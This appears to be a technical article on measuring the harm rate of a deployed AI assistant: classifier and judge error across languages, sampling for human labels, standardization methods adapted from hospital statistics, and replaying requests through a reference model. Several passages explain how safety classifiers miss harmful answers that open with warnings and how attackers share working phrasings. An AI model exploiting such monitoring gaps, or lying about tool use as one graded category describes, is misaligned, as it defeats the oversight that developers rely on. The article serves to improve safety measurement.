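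The guard models were built to screen requests to an AI assistant under a broad safety policy, but here they had to recognize hate speech in deliberately difficult cases. A false positive rate of 60 percent on such cases is almost no guide to the rate on ordinary traffic, so the differences between languages are more informative than the rates themselves. All three researchers have roles at Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behavior online, but they did not test its products.

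A smaller comparison tested guard models on a task closer to their intended use. Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, took 50 harmful prompts in each of four languages and had people label the models' responses as safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard agreed with the human labels on 100 percent of responses in Korean, 86 percent in both Bengali and Telugu, and 70 percent in Swahili. Gemma 3, a general-purpose model prompted to act as a guard, agreed on 88 percent in Korean, 80 percent in Bengali, 76 percent in Telugu and 64 percent in Swahili.

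With only 50 responses, 70 percent agreement in Swahili is compatible with a true figure anywhere from 56 to 81 percent. The 30-point gap between Korean and Swahili is still too wide to be chance. In simulations by Sabadin and colleagues, five languages with the same 10 percent error rate and 50 cases each had an average gap of 9.7 points between best and worst. However, the annotators read Korean translations of the responses, so a translation error could look like a guard error.

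The judge performed poorly on Swahili in this test, but a different judge performed fairly well on it in the joint exercise, which also used different prompts. A developer therefore can't look up the error rate for a language and has to measure its own classifier on its own traffic.

Two studies found more encouraging results. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge 60,000 responses in twelve South Asian languages, and bilingual annotators checked 3,000 of them. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was about 0.64 between GPT-4o and the annotators and 0.67 among the annotators, so replacing GPT-4o with another person might not have helped much. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises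 Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o disagreed with people on only 4.6 percent of a 300-prompt sample and judged more harshly than they did. However, that is only about 14 disagreements, too few to compare ten languages, and people judged the responses in less widely used languages from machine translations into English. Both teams had given GPT-4o instructions for the task they tested.

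High agreement can also mean very little when harm is rare. At 2.8 harms per 100,000 outputs, a classifier that never flagged anything would be right about 99.997 percent of the time. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges the same responses in English and five translations. One judge, Command-A, gave matching safety verdicts 98.67 percent of the time on advice in regulated fields such as finance and on automated decisions about people. But it gave nearly every response the same verdict, so its agreement after correction for chance was only 0.09, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The study had no human labels, so it measured the judges' consistency but not their accuracy. All five judges with scores on both kinds of content were more consistent on violence and crime than on advice and decisions.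 A developer should therefore check the classifier separately for each type of harm as well as for each language.

Errors also vary between groups who share a language. Sabadin and colleagues review earlier research in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. In the joint exercise, the judge flagged a ballad about a man with an Afghan name who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but not the English version, whose hero was called Caleb. This is a single example, and the language changed along with the name. Still, if groups like these make up more of the English traffic over time, the flagged rate in the English stratum can rise without any change in harm, and adjusting for language will not remove the rise.

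### Getting labels from people

The direct remedy is to have people label a sample of outputs, but when harm is rare, a simple random sample has to be very large. To estimate a harm rate to within 20 percent, reviewers need to find about 96 harms. That takes about 4.8 million labels in English, where the rate is 2 harms per 100,000 outputs, and about 1.6 million in other languages, where it is 6 per 100,000.

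Reviewers can do far better by concentrating on outputs that are likely to be harmful, most simply by reading every flagged output. In the worked example, they read 2,000 flagged outputs a week and confirm that 200 are harmful, and the developer charts the 200. If true harm doubles, the confirmed count doubles too, so the ratio is 2.00 instead of 1.10. A 20 percent rise is noticeable because it adds 40 to a count that typically varies by about 14. This method assumes that the classifier's sensitivity stays constant in each language, because reviewers don't see the harms it misses.

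Reviewers also need to label some unflagged outputs to estimate how many harms the classifier missed. Many classifiers score each output and flag those above a threshold, so outputs just below the threshold are a good place to look. The developer samples each language separately, takes a larger share of these near-threshold outputs, and uses weights to correct for the oversampling. If reviewers read one in ten outputs from a group, each harm they find there counts as ten.

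The table shows a week's sample from the 2 million requests in other languages, with 120 true harms, of which the classifier caught 72.

| Group | Outputs | True harms | Labelled | Harms found | Weight | Estimated harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,072 | 72 | 1,072 | 72 | 1 | 72 |
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 40 | 2,000 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Everything else | 1,978,928 | 8 | 2,000 | 0 | 989 | 0 |
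| Total | 2,000,000 | 120 | 5,072 | 76 | | 112 |

With 5,072 labels the estimate is 112, close to the true 120. A simple random sample of the same size would contain 0.3 harms on average.

The estimate is weakest in the last group. A single harm found there would add 989 to the estimate, and even if reviewers found none in 2,000 outputs, the group's rate could still be as high as 150 per 100,000. The developer could track only the first two groups from week to week and collect labels from the last group over a year. If reviewers found no harms in that year, the upper limit on the group's rate would fall to about 3 per 100,000.

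Reviewers make mistakes too. Korea's four reviewers in the joint exercise disagreed significantly in several cases, and sometimes one changed their verdict on a second reading. A reviewer who wrongly marks one harmless output in 1,000 as harmful would find two false harms in the last group, adding almost 2,000 to the estimate. A second person should check every harm found there without knowing the first verdict. It also makes sense to hide the classifier's verdict from reviewers, as the Japanese team recommended after the exercise.

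### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines many machine labels with a small number of human ones. It subtracts the classifier's label from the human label for each item in the human-labelled sample, counting harmful as 1 and harmless as 0, and adds the average difference to the flagged rate in all traffic. In other languages, the flagged rate is 53.6 per 100,000 and the average difference is −47.6 per 100,000, so the estimated harm rate is 6.0 per 100,000.

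The developer doesn't need to know the classifier's sensitivity or specificity. Even if the classifier is poor, the estimate is right on average as long as the human labels are correct and the sample is random, or weighted to correct for oversampling. Because the labels come from current traffic, the developer also doesn't have to assume that error rates measured last year still hold.

For rare harms, though, the method saves little labeling by itself. In a random sample, only 6 of every 100,000 outputs are harmful, but the human and classifier labels differ on 52.4, made up of 50 false alarms and 2.4 misses. The basic method therefore needs nearly nine times as many labels as using human labels alone for the same precision. A tuned version gives the classifier less influence when its flags are unreliable, but here it would reduce the number of labels by only about 4 percent. Among adversarial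 prompts, with 200 harms per 100,000 and the English error rates, the reduction would be up to three quarters.

When harm is rare, most of the improvement in the estimate comes from oversampling. For the sample in the table, prediction-powered inference starts from 1,072 flags, subtracts 1,000 false alarms and adds 40 estimated misses, which gives 112, the same result as the weights.

### Changing the classifier

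When developers improve a classifier, the system can look safer than it did before. If a new version raises specificity in other languages from 99.95 to 99.98 percent, the flagged rate in those languages drops from 53.6 to 23.6 per 100,000. The overall flagged rate falls from 20 to 14 per 100,000, although the assistant is as harmful as before.

The developer should therefore freeze the classifier that scored the reference period and keep using it for the chart. That requires a copy that no outside supplier can alter or withdraw. When the classifier has to be replaced, the old and new versions should both score the same outputs for several weeks. If the developer still has the outputs from the reference period, the new version can score those too, to produce new reference rates. If not, the developer has to use the scores from the overlapping weeks to convert the old rates to new ones.

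A single factor for converting one classifier's harm rate to another's won't work for all traffic. When Shin and Hwang graded the same Llama 3.1 responses with two classifiers, Gemma 3 rated 37.8 percent of the Korean responses unsafe and Qwen3Guard 36.1 percent, but in Swahili the figures were 55.9 and 14.7 percent. The factor also depends on the model that wrote the responses. Changing from Gemma 3 to Qwen3Guard cut the measured Swahili rate by 74 percent for Llama 3.1 but by 63 percent for Qwen3 8B.

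Switching between judges that mostly agree can still noticeably change the measured harm rate. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 judge 3,150 responses, and the shares they rated unsafe differed by only 1.93 percentage points. But GPT-4o had rated about 13 percent of the responses unsafe, so switching judges would shift the measured rate by roughly a seventh.

A classifier's error rates can change even when the classifier is frozen, because the outputs it grades can change. In the joint exercise, the most common reason for disagreement was a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help, which the judge often accepted. If a new release of an assistant adds warnings to the same harmful answers, a classifier with this weakness will miss more of them and the chart will show an improvement. Any risk model trained on those labels will also underestimate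 risk. Human reviewers should therefore label a fresh sample at every release of the assistant, including unflagged outputs from each language, and compare the classifier's sensitivity before and after.

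## Stratifying and standardizing the harm rate

Once the developer has chosen what to adjust for and has labels it trusts, the adjustment is mostly arithmetic. The developer sorts every request into a stratum, then divides the number of harmful outputs in each stratum by the number of requests to get that stratum's harm rate. It then combines the stratum rates into a single figure, which is called standardization. Clinical statisticians do this in two ways, and both have faults that matter for AI.

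### How finely to divide the traffic

In 1882 the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard asked whether doctors died younger than other men. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014) reprints his figures for 1815 to 1870, when 341 doctors died. At the death rates of all Danish men of the same ages, 301 would have died. The ratio of actual to expected deaths was therefore 1.13, which made medicine look unhealthy. But doctors lived mostly in towns, where people died sooner. When Westergaard used separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside, the expected number rose to 392 and the ratio fell to 0.87.

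Westergaard advised dividing the data until further division no longer changes the result. A developer who has stratified by language can add topic and check whether the ratio changes. But with more divisions, each stratum soon has very few harms. Ten languages, twenty topics and a yes-or-no label for attacks make 400 strata, so a week with 474 harms would average little more than one harm per stratum.

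The running example has only three strata, so it doesn't have this problem. In the later week, when the mix was 70, 28 and 2 percent, the original example had 708 harms, exactly as expected. In a new version, the system gets worse only in the other-languages stratum, where the harm rate is 9 per 100,000 instead of 6.

| Stratum | Requests | Harms | Harms per 100,000 | Reference rate | Expected harms | Observed-to-expected ratio |
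|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, English | 7,000,000 | 140 | 2 | 2 | 140 | 1.00 |
| Routine, other languages | 2,800,000 | 252 | 9 | 6 | 168 | 1.50 |
| Adversarial prompts | 200,000 | 400 | 200 | 200 | 400 | 1.00 |
| All requests | 10,000,000 | 792 | 7.92 | | 708 | 1.12 |

### Indirect and direct standardization

For each stratum, let a be its share of current traffic and s its share of traffic in the reference period. Let r be its current harm rate and q its harm rate in the reference period. Σ means "add up over all strata".

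Indirect standardization applies the reference rates to the current mix:

observed-to-expected ratio = Σ a × r / Σ a × q

Direct standardization applies the current rates to the reference mix:

directly standardized rate = Σ s × r

Dividing this rate by the reference period's crude rate, Σ s × q, gives a ratio that statisticians call the comparative mortality figure when the outcome is death.

In the example, the indirect ratio is 792 / 708, or 1.12. The directly standardized rate is 0.80 × 2 + 0.19 × 9 + 0.01 × 200, or 5.31 per 100,000. Dividing this by the baseline rate of 4.74 also gives 1.12. The two ratios agree because other languages account for about 24 percent of expected harms under either mix, so a 50 percent increase there adds about 12 percent to the total. The ratios can differ a lot when a stratum's share of expected harms changes.

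Keiding and Clayton trace both methods to F. G. P. Neison, an English actuary who apparently worked them out over Christmas 1843 to rebut a paper that compared districts by average age at death.

The indirect method needs less data because it uses the current number of requests in each stratum but only the total number of harms. This helped researchers studying England's falling birth rate, because English birth records did not give the mother's age. They used the 1891 birth rates of Swedish women at each age to calculate how many births to expect. A developer might have a similar problem if users report harms by email and it can't match the reports to logged requests. It could still calculate the overall ratio, but not the ratio for each stratum.

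### When strata are too small for the direct method

The direct method needs a reliable current harm rate for every stratum. A smaller product might receive 1 million requests a week, of which 80.9 percent are routine English, 19 percent are in other languages and 0.1 percent are adversarial. At the reference rates it would have about 30 harms, including 2 from its 1,000 adversarial prompts. The direct method gives those prompts a weight of 1 percent, their share in the reference mix, so each harm among them counts ten times. One more adversarial harm would raise the directly standardized rate by 21 percent but the indirect ratio by only 3 percent. The direct figure would typically vary by about 32 percent from week to week by chance alone, and the indirect one by about 18 percent.

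If there are no adversarial prompts, the stratum has no current rate and the direct formula can't be used. *Direct risk standardisation* (Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell, 2013) gives an example of what happens when an analyst ignores the missing stratum. One hospital has death rates of 20 percent for children, 10 percent for adults and 20 percent for the elderly. A second hospital admits no children, and its death rates for the other two groups are a fifth higher, at 12 and 24 percent. With national weights of 25, 50 and 25 percent, the first hospital's standardized rate is 15 percent and the second's is 12 percent, so the worse hospital looks better. If the second hospital's weights are rescaled to total 100 percent, its rate rises to 16 percent. The hospitals are then in the right order, but the difference between them is still understated.

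The indirect ratio is therefore usually the practical choice for weekly monitoring of one system against its own past. A team with a very large deployment and a few broad strata can also calculate the directly standardized rate.

### What the overall ratio conceals

The overall ratio of 1.12 in the example is an average of the three stratum ratios, weighted by expected harms. Users of other languages face a 50 percent higher risk than before, but the overall ratio shows an increase of only 12 percent because their stratum supplies just 168 of the 708 expected harms. An increase in a smaller group can have almost no effect on the overall ratio. If the rate tripled in a single language with 1 percent of traffic and 6 expected harms, the overall ratio would rise by less than 0.02.

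Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out. If the English rate had fallen from 2 to 0.8 per 100,000 in the same week, English requests would have produced 56 harms instead of 140. The total would have been 708 and the ratio 1.00, even though the rate in other languages had still risen by 50 percent.

The remedy is to show the stratum ratios beside the overall ratio. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa, who wrote some of the standard work on these methods, warned that "no single summary statistic can be a substitute for a detailed comparison" of the underlying rates (quoted in Keiding and Clayton).

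Stratum ratios can also provide stronger statistical evidence. The usual approximation for the standard error of an observed-to-expected ratio, which measures how much the ratio typically varies by chance, is:

standard error = √(observed harms) / expected harms

For the whole week, the standard error is √792 / 708, or 0.04, so the ratio of 1.12 is three standard errors above 1. For other languages, it is √252 / 168, or 0.09, so the ratio of 1.50 is more than five standard errors above 1.

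This formula assumes that harms occur independently and that the reference rates are exact. The second assumption fails badly if the reference period is a single week, because the rates then come from only 474 harms. The expected count of 708 could easily be off by 34, and the observed count typically varies by 28 through chance. With both errors included, the 84 excess harms are only about 1.9 standard errors, which is weak evidence that anything has changed. The excess in other languages is still 3.8 standard errors, because it doesn't depend on the uncertain reference rate for attacks. With a reference period of ten similar weeks, the overall excess is 2.8 standard errors. A developer should therefore make the reference period many times longer than each period compared with it.

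### Splitting a rise into mix and rates

The crude rate in the example rose from 4.74 to 7.92 per 100,000, an increase of 3.18. A manager will probably want to know how much of the increase came from the traffic and how much from the system.

The natural calculation changes the mix first and the rates second. With the new mix and the old rates, the crude rate would have been 7.08, so 2.34 of the rise came from the mix. The other 0.84 came from the higher rate in other languages. In symbols:

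rise = Σ (a − s) × q + Σ a × (r − q)

But the developer could equally well have changed the rates first in the calculation. With the old mix and the new rates, the crude rate would have been 5.31. Calculated this way, the rates contributed 0.57 and the mix 2.61.

The two answers differ by 0.27 per 100,000, or 27 harms a week. Other languages gained 900,000 requests, and the change in the system added a risk of 3 per 100,000 to each of them. These 27 harms would not have occurred if either the traffic or the system had stayed the same, and the data can't show which change to attribute them to.

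Kitagawa's solution in 1955 was to divide the joint part equally. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out her formula, which uses the average of the two periods' rates to measure the effect of the mix, and the average of the two periods' shares to measure the effect of the rates:

rise = Σ (a − s) × (r + q) / 2 + Σ (r − q) × (a + s) / 2

This gives 2.475 for the mix and 0.705 for the rates. Kitagawa also had a version that reports the joint part separately.

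| Method | From the mix | From the rates | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first | 2.34 | 0.84 | |
| Change the rates first | 2.61 | 0.57 | |
| Average the two periods | 2.475 | 0.705 | |
| Report the joint part separately | 2.34 | 0.57 | 0.27 |

Researchers have not agreed on which of these to use. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) uses a formula equivalent to the first row. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), which studies how exposed jobs are to AI, reports the joint part separately in its main results and divides it equally in an appendix. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) notes that the choice has little effect when the joint part is close to zero but can change the answer considerably when that part is large.

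There is a good case for using the first row in monitoring. Its 0.84 per 100,000 corresponds to the 84 harms above the expected count, so the split will match the observed-to-expected ratio. But the developer should choose a method before seeing the data. Otherwise, a developer that wants to blame its users can attribute 82 percent of the rise to traffic, while a critic can use the same figures to attribute 74 percent to it.

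The split needs only each stratum's rate and share. Oaxaca and Sierminska note that researchers can therefore do the calculation without individual records. A developer could publish these figures for others to check without releasing anyone's conversations.

### Why two indirect ratios are not comparable

Suppose two deployments of an assistant behave identically and differ only in their mix of traffic. Both produce 4 harms per 100,000 routine requests in English, 6 per 100,000 in other languages and 200 per 100,000 adversarial prompts. The reference rates are 2, 6 and 200, so both deployments have twice the reference rate for routine English requests and match it in the other two categories.

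| | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|
| Mix (English / other languages / adversarial) | 90 / 9 / 1 | 50 / 45 / 5 |
| Observed harms per 100,000 | 6.14 | 14.70 |
| Expected harms per 100,000 | 4.34 | 13.70 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.41 | 1.07 |
| Directly standardized ratio, at a mix of 80 / 19 / 1 | 1.34 | 1.34 |

English requests supply 41 percent of A's expected harms but only 7 percent of B's, so doubling the English rate adds 41 percent to A's total and 7 percent to B's. Each ratio is correct for its own deployment, since A did produce 41 percent more harm than its traffic would have produced at reference rates, but it would be wrong to conclude from the two ratios that A behaves worse than B.

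The ratios can even put A and B in the wrong order. If B's English rate rose to 5 per 100,000, B would be worse than A in English and equal to it everywhere else, but B's ratio would be only 1.11, still below A's.

The same thing can happen within one deployment over time. If A's traffic gradually became like B's, its ratio would fall from 1.41 to 1.07, and the system would appear to improve even though it hadn't changed. A ratio above 1 is still a reason to investigate, but a trend in the ratio is hard to interpret if the traffic mix has changed a lot.

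The problem disappears if the harm rate differs from the reference by the same proportion in every stratum. If every rate doubled, both ratios would be 2.00 whatever the mix. AI systems seem unlikely to change so evenly, since a new release may well get better at refusing attacks but worse in some languages.

The British statistician Udny Yule pointed out this fault in 1934 and, according to Keiding and Clayton, judged the indirect method "hardly a method of standardisation at all". Hospitals went on comparing indirect ratios, and researchers have since tried to find out how much harm this does.

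### How large the distortion is in hospitals

Pouw, Peelen and colleagues (2013), in *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio*, studied 61 Dutch hospitals, where the share of urgent admissions ranged from 38 to 76 percent. They held each hospital's observed and expected death rates for urgent and non-urgent patients fixed, then recalculated its ratio of observed to expected deaths as if it had the average share of urgent patients. The ratios changed by −2.6 to 5.5 percent, and no hospital changed category (better than expected, as expected or worse than expected).

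The results were less reassuring when Pouw and colleagues repeated the exercise with a score for patients' other illnesses. The hospitals' ratios changed by between −6.7 and 29.5 percent, and eight hospitals changed category. One hospital's ratio rose from 0.95 to 1.23, which moved it from 23rd place to 57th. Some of that may be noise, because two of the seven illness groups each contained only about 1 percent of patients. When they used the illness mix of one other hospital instead of the average, they could find a mix that changed the category of 35 of the 61 hospitals.

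Pouw and colleagues also looked at single hospitals over time, which is closer to what an AI developer would do. Replacing a hospital's 2009 share of urgent patients with its average for 2006 to 2009 changed its ratio by at most 4 percent. Making the same replacement for the illness score lowered one hospital's ratio from 0.97 to 0.79. They varied only one of the Dutch model's nine characteristics at a time, so the combined effect could be larger.

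The distortion occurs only if hospitals differ from the standard by different proportions for different patients, and there was evidence that they did. The effect of urgency on the risk of death varied between hospitals in 19 of the 50 diagnosis groups, whereas chance would produce two or three at the statistical threshold used.

Evans, Seaton and Manktelow (2013), in *Quantifying the Potential Bias when Directly Comparing Standardised Mortality Ratios*, isolated the distortion more directly, using data on 7,243 very premature babies in 11 British neonatal units. They estimated the risk of death for each kind of baby in one unit, then calculated the mortality ratio every other unit would have had if its babies had faced the same risks. Dividing one unit's ratio by another's should then have given 1, but the results ranged from 0.79 to 1.68. Among the three units that provided the most intensive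 care, and so had similar patients, the range was only 0.92 to 1.00.

The highest values came from a unit with 236 babies and 11 deaths, too few to estimate its risks well, and Evans and colleagues warn that these values may be too high. Their study also suggests that comparing only AI deployments with similar traffic would reduce the distortion but not eliminate it. They measured how much the patient mixes of two units overlapped, on a scale where 1 means identical. Among pairs that scored above 0.9, five still had ratios that differed by more than 20 percent. The size of the distortion also depends on how unevenly performance departs from the reference, which can't be determined by comparing traffic alone.

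These figures don't carry over directly to AI. In the running example, adversarial prompts are 100 times as risky as routine English requests, and their share can double in a week, so the distortion could be larger than in the Dutch hospitals. It could also be negligible if releases tend to improve or worsen for all types of request at once. A developer can measure the distortion in its own system by repeating the Dutch calculation with its past traffic mixes.

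### A ratio that improves as care gets worse

Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer (2021), in *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?*, approached the issue with algebra. They listed five properties that a fair measure of hospital deaths should have:

1. It rises whenever the death rate of any group of patients in the hospital rises.
2. It does not depend on the hospital's mix of patients.
3. It does not depend on the hospital's size.
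4. It gives the same value to hospitals that perform equally well.
5. It ranks a hospital ahead of another if it does at least as well for every group of patients and better for one.

The indirect ratio has only the first and third properties when the reference rates come from separate data, and none of the properties when they come from the same hospitals it is used to evaluate.

The loss of the first property is the most alarming. In one of their examples, one hospital treats all the patients of a certain kind, so the expected death rate for those patients is the hospital's own. On the figures given, if that rate rises from 10 percent to 100 percent, the hospital's ratio of observed to expected deaths falls from about 1.29 to 1.06. The additional deaths raise both counts equally, so the hospital's excess deaths among other patients become smaller relative to the expected total.

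An AI developer would have the same problem if it took its reference rates from a rolling average that includes the current week, or from a pool of products where one product receives nearly all the attacks. It can avoid this by fixing the reference period in advance.

Roessler and colleagues used only invented figures, so they show that these failures can happen but not how often they do. They don't offer a replacement, because the direct method doesn't work reliably when hospitals have few or no patients in some strata.

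### Standardizing by risk

Nicholl and colleagues propose a way to keep the direct method when there are too many strata for it. Instead of grouping patients by their characteristics, they group them by predicted risk:

1. Fit a risk model to the patients of all hospitals together, so that each patient has a predicted probability of death.
2. Divide the patients into about ten risk categories with roughly equal numbers of deaths in each.
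3. Calculate each hospital's actual death rate in every category.
4. Average those rates, using each category's share of all patients as its weight.

Every hospital gets the same weights, so the results are comparable, and with only ten categories an empty one is unlikely.

They tried this on about 6 million admissions to 146 English hospitals in 2007 and 2008, with a model that distinguished more than 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics. No hospital had patients in every combination, so the weights in the ordinary direct method never added up to 100 percent and often came to less than 80. Even after rescaling, its results differed noticeably from those of the new method. Two of the eight worst hospitals on the ordinary method were not among the worst 40 on the new one. Ten categories were enough, since they ranked the hospitals almost exactly as 25 did, with a correlation of 0.998.

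The new results were also very close to the indirect ratios. That is reassuring about English hospitals, but it means the study did not really test the repair. The hospitals had similar patients, which is when indirect ratios are least misleading. Nicholl and colleagues say they don't know at what point to abandon the indirect method.

One stated limit of the method is that it is exact only if everyone in a category has the same risk, and this is a weakness when it is applied to AI. For example, a category might contain routine requests in Hindi and medical questions in English, both with a predicted risk of 6 per 100,000. Suppose a new release doubles the harm rate for the Hindi requests and leaves the rate for the medical questions unchanged. Two deployments of this release will get different results if one has more Hindi in that category, even though they behave identically. More categories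 will not help, because the risk model assigns both kinds of request the same risk, so the developer would still need to look at Hindi separately.

Every version of standardization is limited by the quality of the predicted risks it uses, and Nicholl and colleagues think the choice of risk model probably matters more than the choice between methods.

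## Estimating the expected harm of each request

To calculate an expected count, the developer needs a probability of harm for every request. The developer can use the harm rate of the request's stratum, but only if each stratum contains enough harms to measure its rate. The earlier division by language, topic and attack produced 400 strata. Dividing those further by four user groups and by whether the request has an attached file would produce 3,200. Ten weeks of traffic like the reference week in the running example contain 4,740 harms, an average of about 1.5 per stratum, and many strata would have none.

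### From strata to a risk model

A risk model estimates the effect of each characteristic once, using all the traffic, and then combines the effects. The usual form is logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the request's probability of a harmful output, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. Each x is 1 if the request has a certain characteristic and 0 if it doesn't. Each b is the amount which that characteristic adds to the logarithm of the odds, and b₀ is the starting value for a request with none of them. Solving for p gives:

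p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Suppose routine English requests produce 2 harms per 100,000, so b₀ is −10.82. Another language triples the odds, which adds 1.10, and an attack multiplies them by about 100, which adds 4.61. For an attack in another language, the sum is −5.11, which gives a predicted rate of about 600 per 100,000. The model can make this prediction even if the reference period contained very few such attacks. It has only 34 coefficients for all 3,200 strata, so there are about 140 harms per coefficient.

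The saving depends on the assumption that using a language other than English triples the odds of harm for attacks, just as it does for recipes. If the developer trained the system to resist attacks mainly in English, the true rate could be far above 600. The developer can add a separate term for attacks in other languages, but estimating each extra term requires data on harms.

The developer must know these characteristics before the system responds. Accounts with earlier harm flags probably carry more risk, but a system that fails more often also produces more flagged accounts. Using only flags from before the end of the reference period avoids this problem.

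The developer also has to decide what counts as one case. Counting each turn (one user message and the response to it) gives the most data, but adjusting for the risk of later turns can hide danger that the system itself encouraged. Turns are not independent either. If one attacker sends 50 versions of a prompt and 20 succeed, the count rises by 20, although the evidence is closer to that of a single event.

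Counting users comes closest to counting people affected, but it combines everything a person asked in a week. For a chat product, the conversation is probably the best compromise. The model then uses the opening message to predict the chance that the conversation will contain at least one harmful output, and the observed count must include each such conversation once, however many harmful outputs it contains.

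### Fitting the model when harms are rare

Ordinary fitting chooses the values of b that make the recorded harms most probable. If a language had 5,000 requests and no harms, the best fit gives it a probability of zero, which is absurd. Penalized fitting prevents this by choosing the values that maximize:

log-likelihood − λ × (b₁² + b₂² + …)

The log-likelihood measures how well the model fits the data, and the penalty pulls each effect toward zero unless there is enough evidence for it. The developer can choose λ by testing several values on weeks left out of the fitting. The developer should leave b₀ out of the penalty so that the predicted harms add up to the observed total in the data used for fitting.

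A simpler remedy is to add half a harm to each count. With K harms in N cases, the estimate becomes (K + ½) / (N + 1), which *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* uses for types of misbehavior with no recorded cases. This is reasonable with hundreds of thousands of conversations, but it gives a language with 5,000 requests and no recorded harms a rate of 10 per 100,000, five times the English rate.

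Ten weeks of traffic also contain 100 million requests, nearly all of them harmless. A developer can keep all 4,740 harms and a random one in 1,000 of the rest, but harms then make up 4.5 percent of the data and the fitted odds are 1,000 times too high. The correction is:

true odds = fitted odds × (share of harmless requests kept / share of harmful requests kept)

In the logistic model, the developer corrects for the sampling by subtracting log(1,000), or 6.91, from b₀. If the developer kept a larger share of requests from some languages than others, or of those near the classifier's threshold, changing b₀ is not enough, and the developer has to weight each request by the inverse of its chance of selection.

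Some datasets cannot be corrected this way because nobody knows how likely each conversation was to be selected. OpenAI tests its models on conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. A risk model fitted to such a dataset might rank requests correctly by risk, but its probabilities would be far too high.

### Why calibration matters more than ranking

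Ranking accuracy is a poor test of a risk model used for monitoring, although researchers often rely on it. They measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen harmless one. If every predicted probability doubles, the ranking stays the same, but the expected count doubles and the observed-to-expected ratio halves. A 50 percent rise in harm would then produce a ratio of 0.75 instead of 1.5.

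The expected count requires a calibrated risk model, meaning one whose predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Matching the total number of harms isn't enough if the traffic mix changes. The risk model in the table predicts too few harms from attacks and too many from routine English requests, and these errors cancel out in the earlier week's traffic mix.

| Stratum | Predicted per 100,000 | Actual per 100,000 | Earlier week: expected | Earlier week: observed | Later week: expected | Later week: observed |
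|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, English | 2.625 | 2 | 210 | 160 | 184 | 140 |
| Routine, other languages | 6 | 6 | 114 | 114 | 168 | 168 |
| Adversarial prompts | 150 | 200 | 150 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
| All requests | | | 474 | 474 | 652 | 708 |

The system behaves identically in both weeks, but the ratio rises from 1.00 to 1.09 because attacks have doubled. Ranking matters insofar as a model that can't separate attacks from routine requests can't be calibrated for both. A model that gave every request the crude rate of 4.74 per 100,000 would also match the total in the earlier week, but it would make no adjustment for the mix of traffic.

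The developer should therefore compare expected and observed harms in weeks it did not use for fitting, first overall and then by stratum and by band of predicted risk. The comparison is less precise when there are fewer harms. Chance moves a total of 474 by about 5 percent, but if the 114 harms in other languages come evenly from nine languages, it moves each language's count by about 28 percent. The smaller languages may therefore need several months of data. The developer should also repeat the check, because the risk attached to a characteristic can change and make the model less accurate.

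### Replaying requests through the reference version

A fitted model is one of three sources for the probabilities. AI developers can also rerun requests, which hospitals cannot do with a patient's treatment.

| Source | Cost | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model fitted to past labelled harms | Thousands of labelled harms, then almost nothing per request | Requests unlike those in the reference period |
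| Replay through the frozen reference version | A second response and a second grading for each request replayed | A replay setup that differs from the live product |
| Repeated sampling of one request | Hundreds to millions of responses per request | A result that applies only to that exact wording |

In a replay, the developer takes a random sample of current requests, generates new responses with the frozen reference version, and grades them with the same harm classifier. The expected count is the harm rate among these responses multiplied by the number of current requests. The developer doesn't have to decide which characteristics to adjust for, because the reference version responds to the full text of each request.

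The cost depends mainly on how many responses the developer generates. If the developer replays 1 million of the earlier week's 10 million requests, it can expect about 47 harms, and a count of that size typically varies by 15 percent by chance. Replaying all 10 million would reduce this variation to about 5 percent but would roughly double the cost of running the assistant.

Attacks can bias a replay even when it runs without errors. Suppose two versions are equally vulnerable to attack, but to different phrasings. Attackers find and share the phrasings that work on the current version, and most of those fail when the developer replays them through the reference version, its predecessor. The expected count is then too low, and the current version looks worse than the reference. Replaying old attacks through the current version has the opposite bias. A developer can run both replays to see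 how much the results differ.

Where a replay begins also matters. A replay that begins in the middle of a conversation already includes the current version's replies and any danger they encouraged. Beginning at the opening message avoids this, but the developer then needs a simulated user to continue the conversation, and simulated users may not behave like real ones.

### What OpenAI found when it tested replay

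OpenAI published the largest test of replay in June 2026. For forecasting, it took prompts from an old deployment and generated responses with a newer model. A baseline for monitoring would use the same method to generate an older model's responses to newer prompts.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from the deployment of GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The researchers excluded business customers, users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data, and conversations with attached files. They cut off each conversation after a randomly chosen user message, had the newer model write the next response, and used GPT-5 to grade it for 20 types of misbehavior. Eleven were kinds of forbidden content, such as hate, and most of the other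 nine were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about using a tool. After the newer model's release, they graded its real responses the same way.

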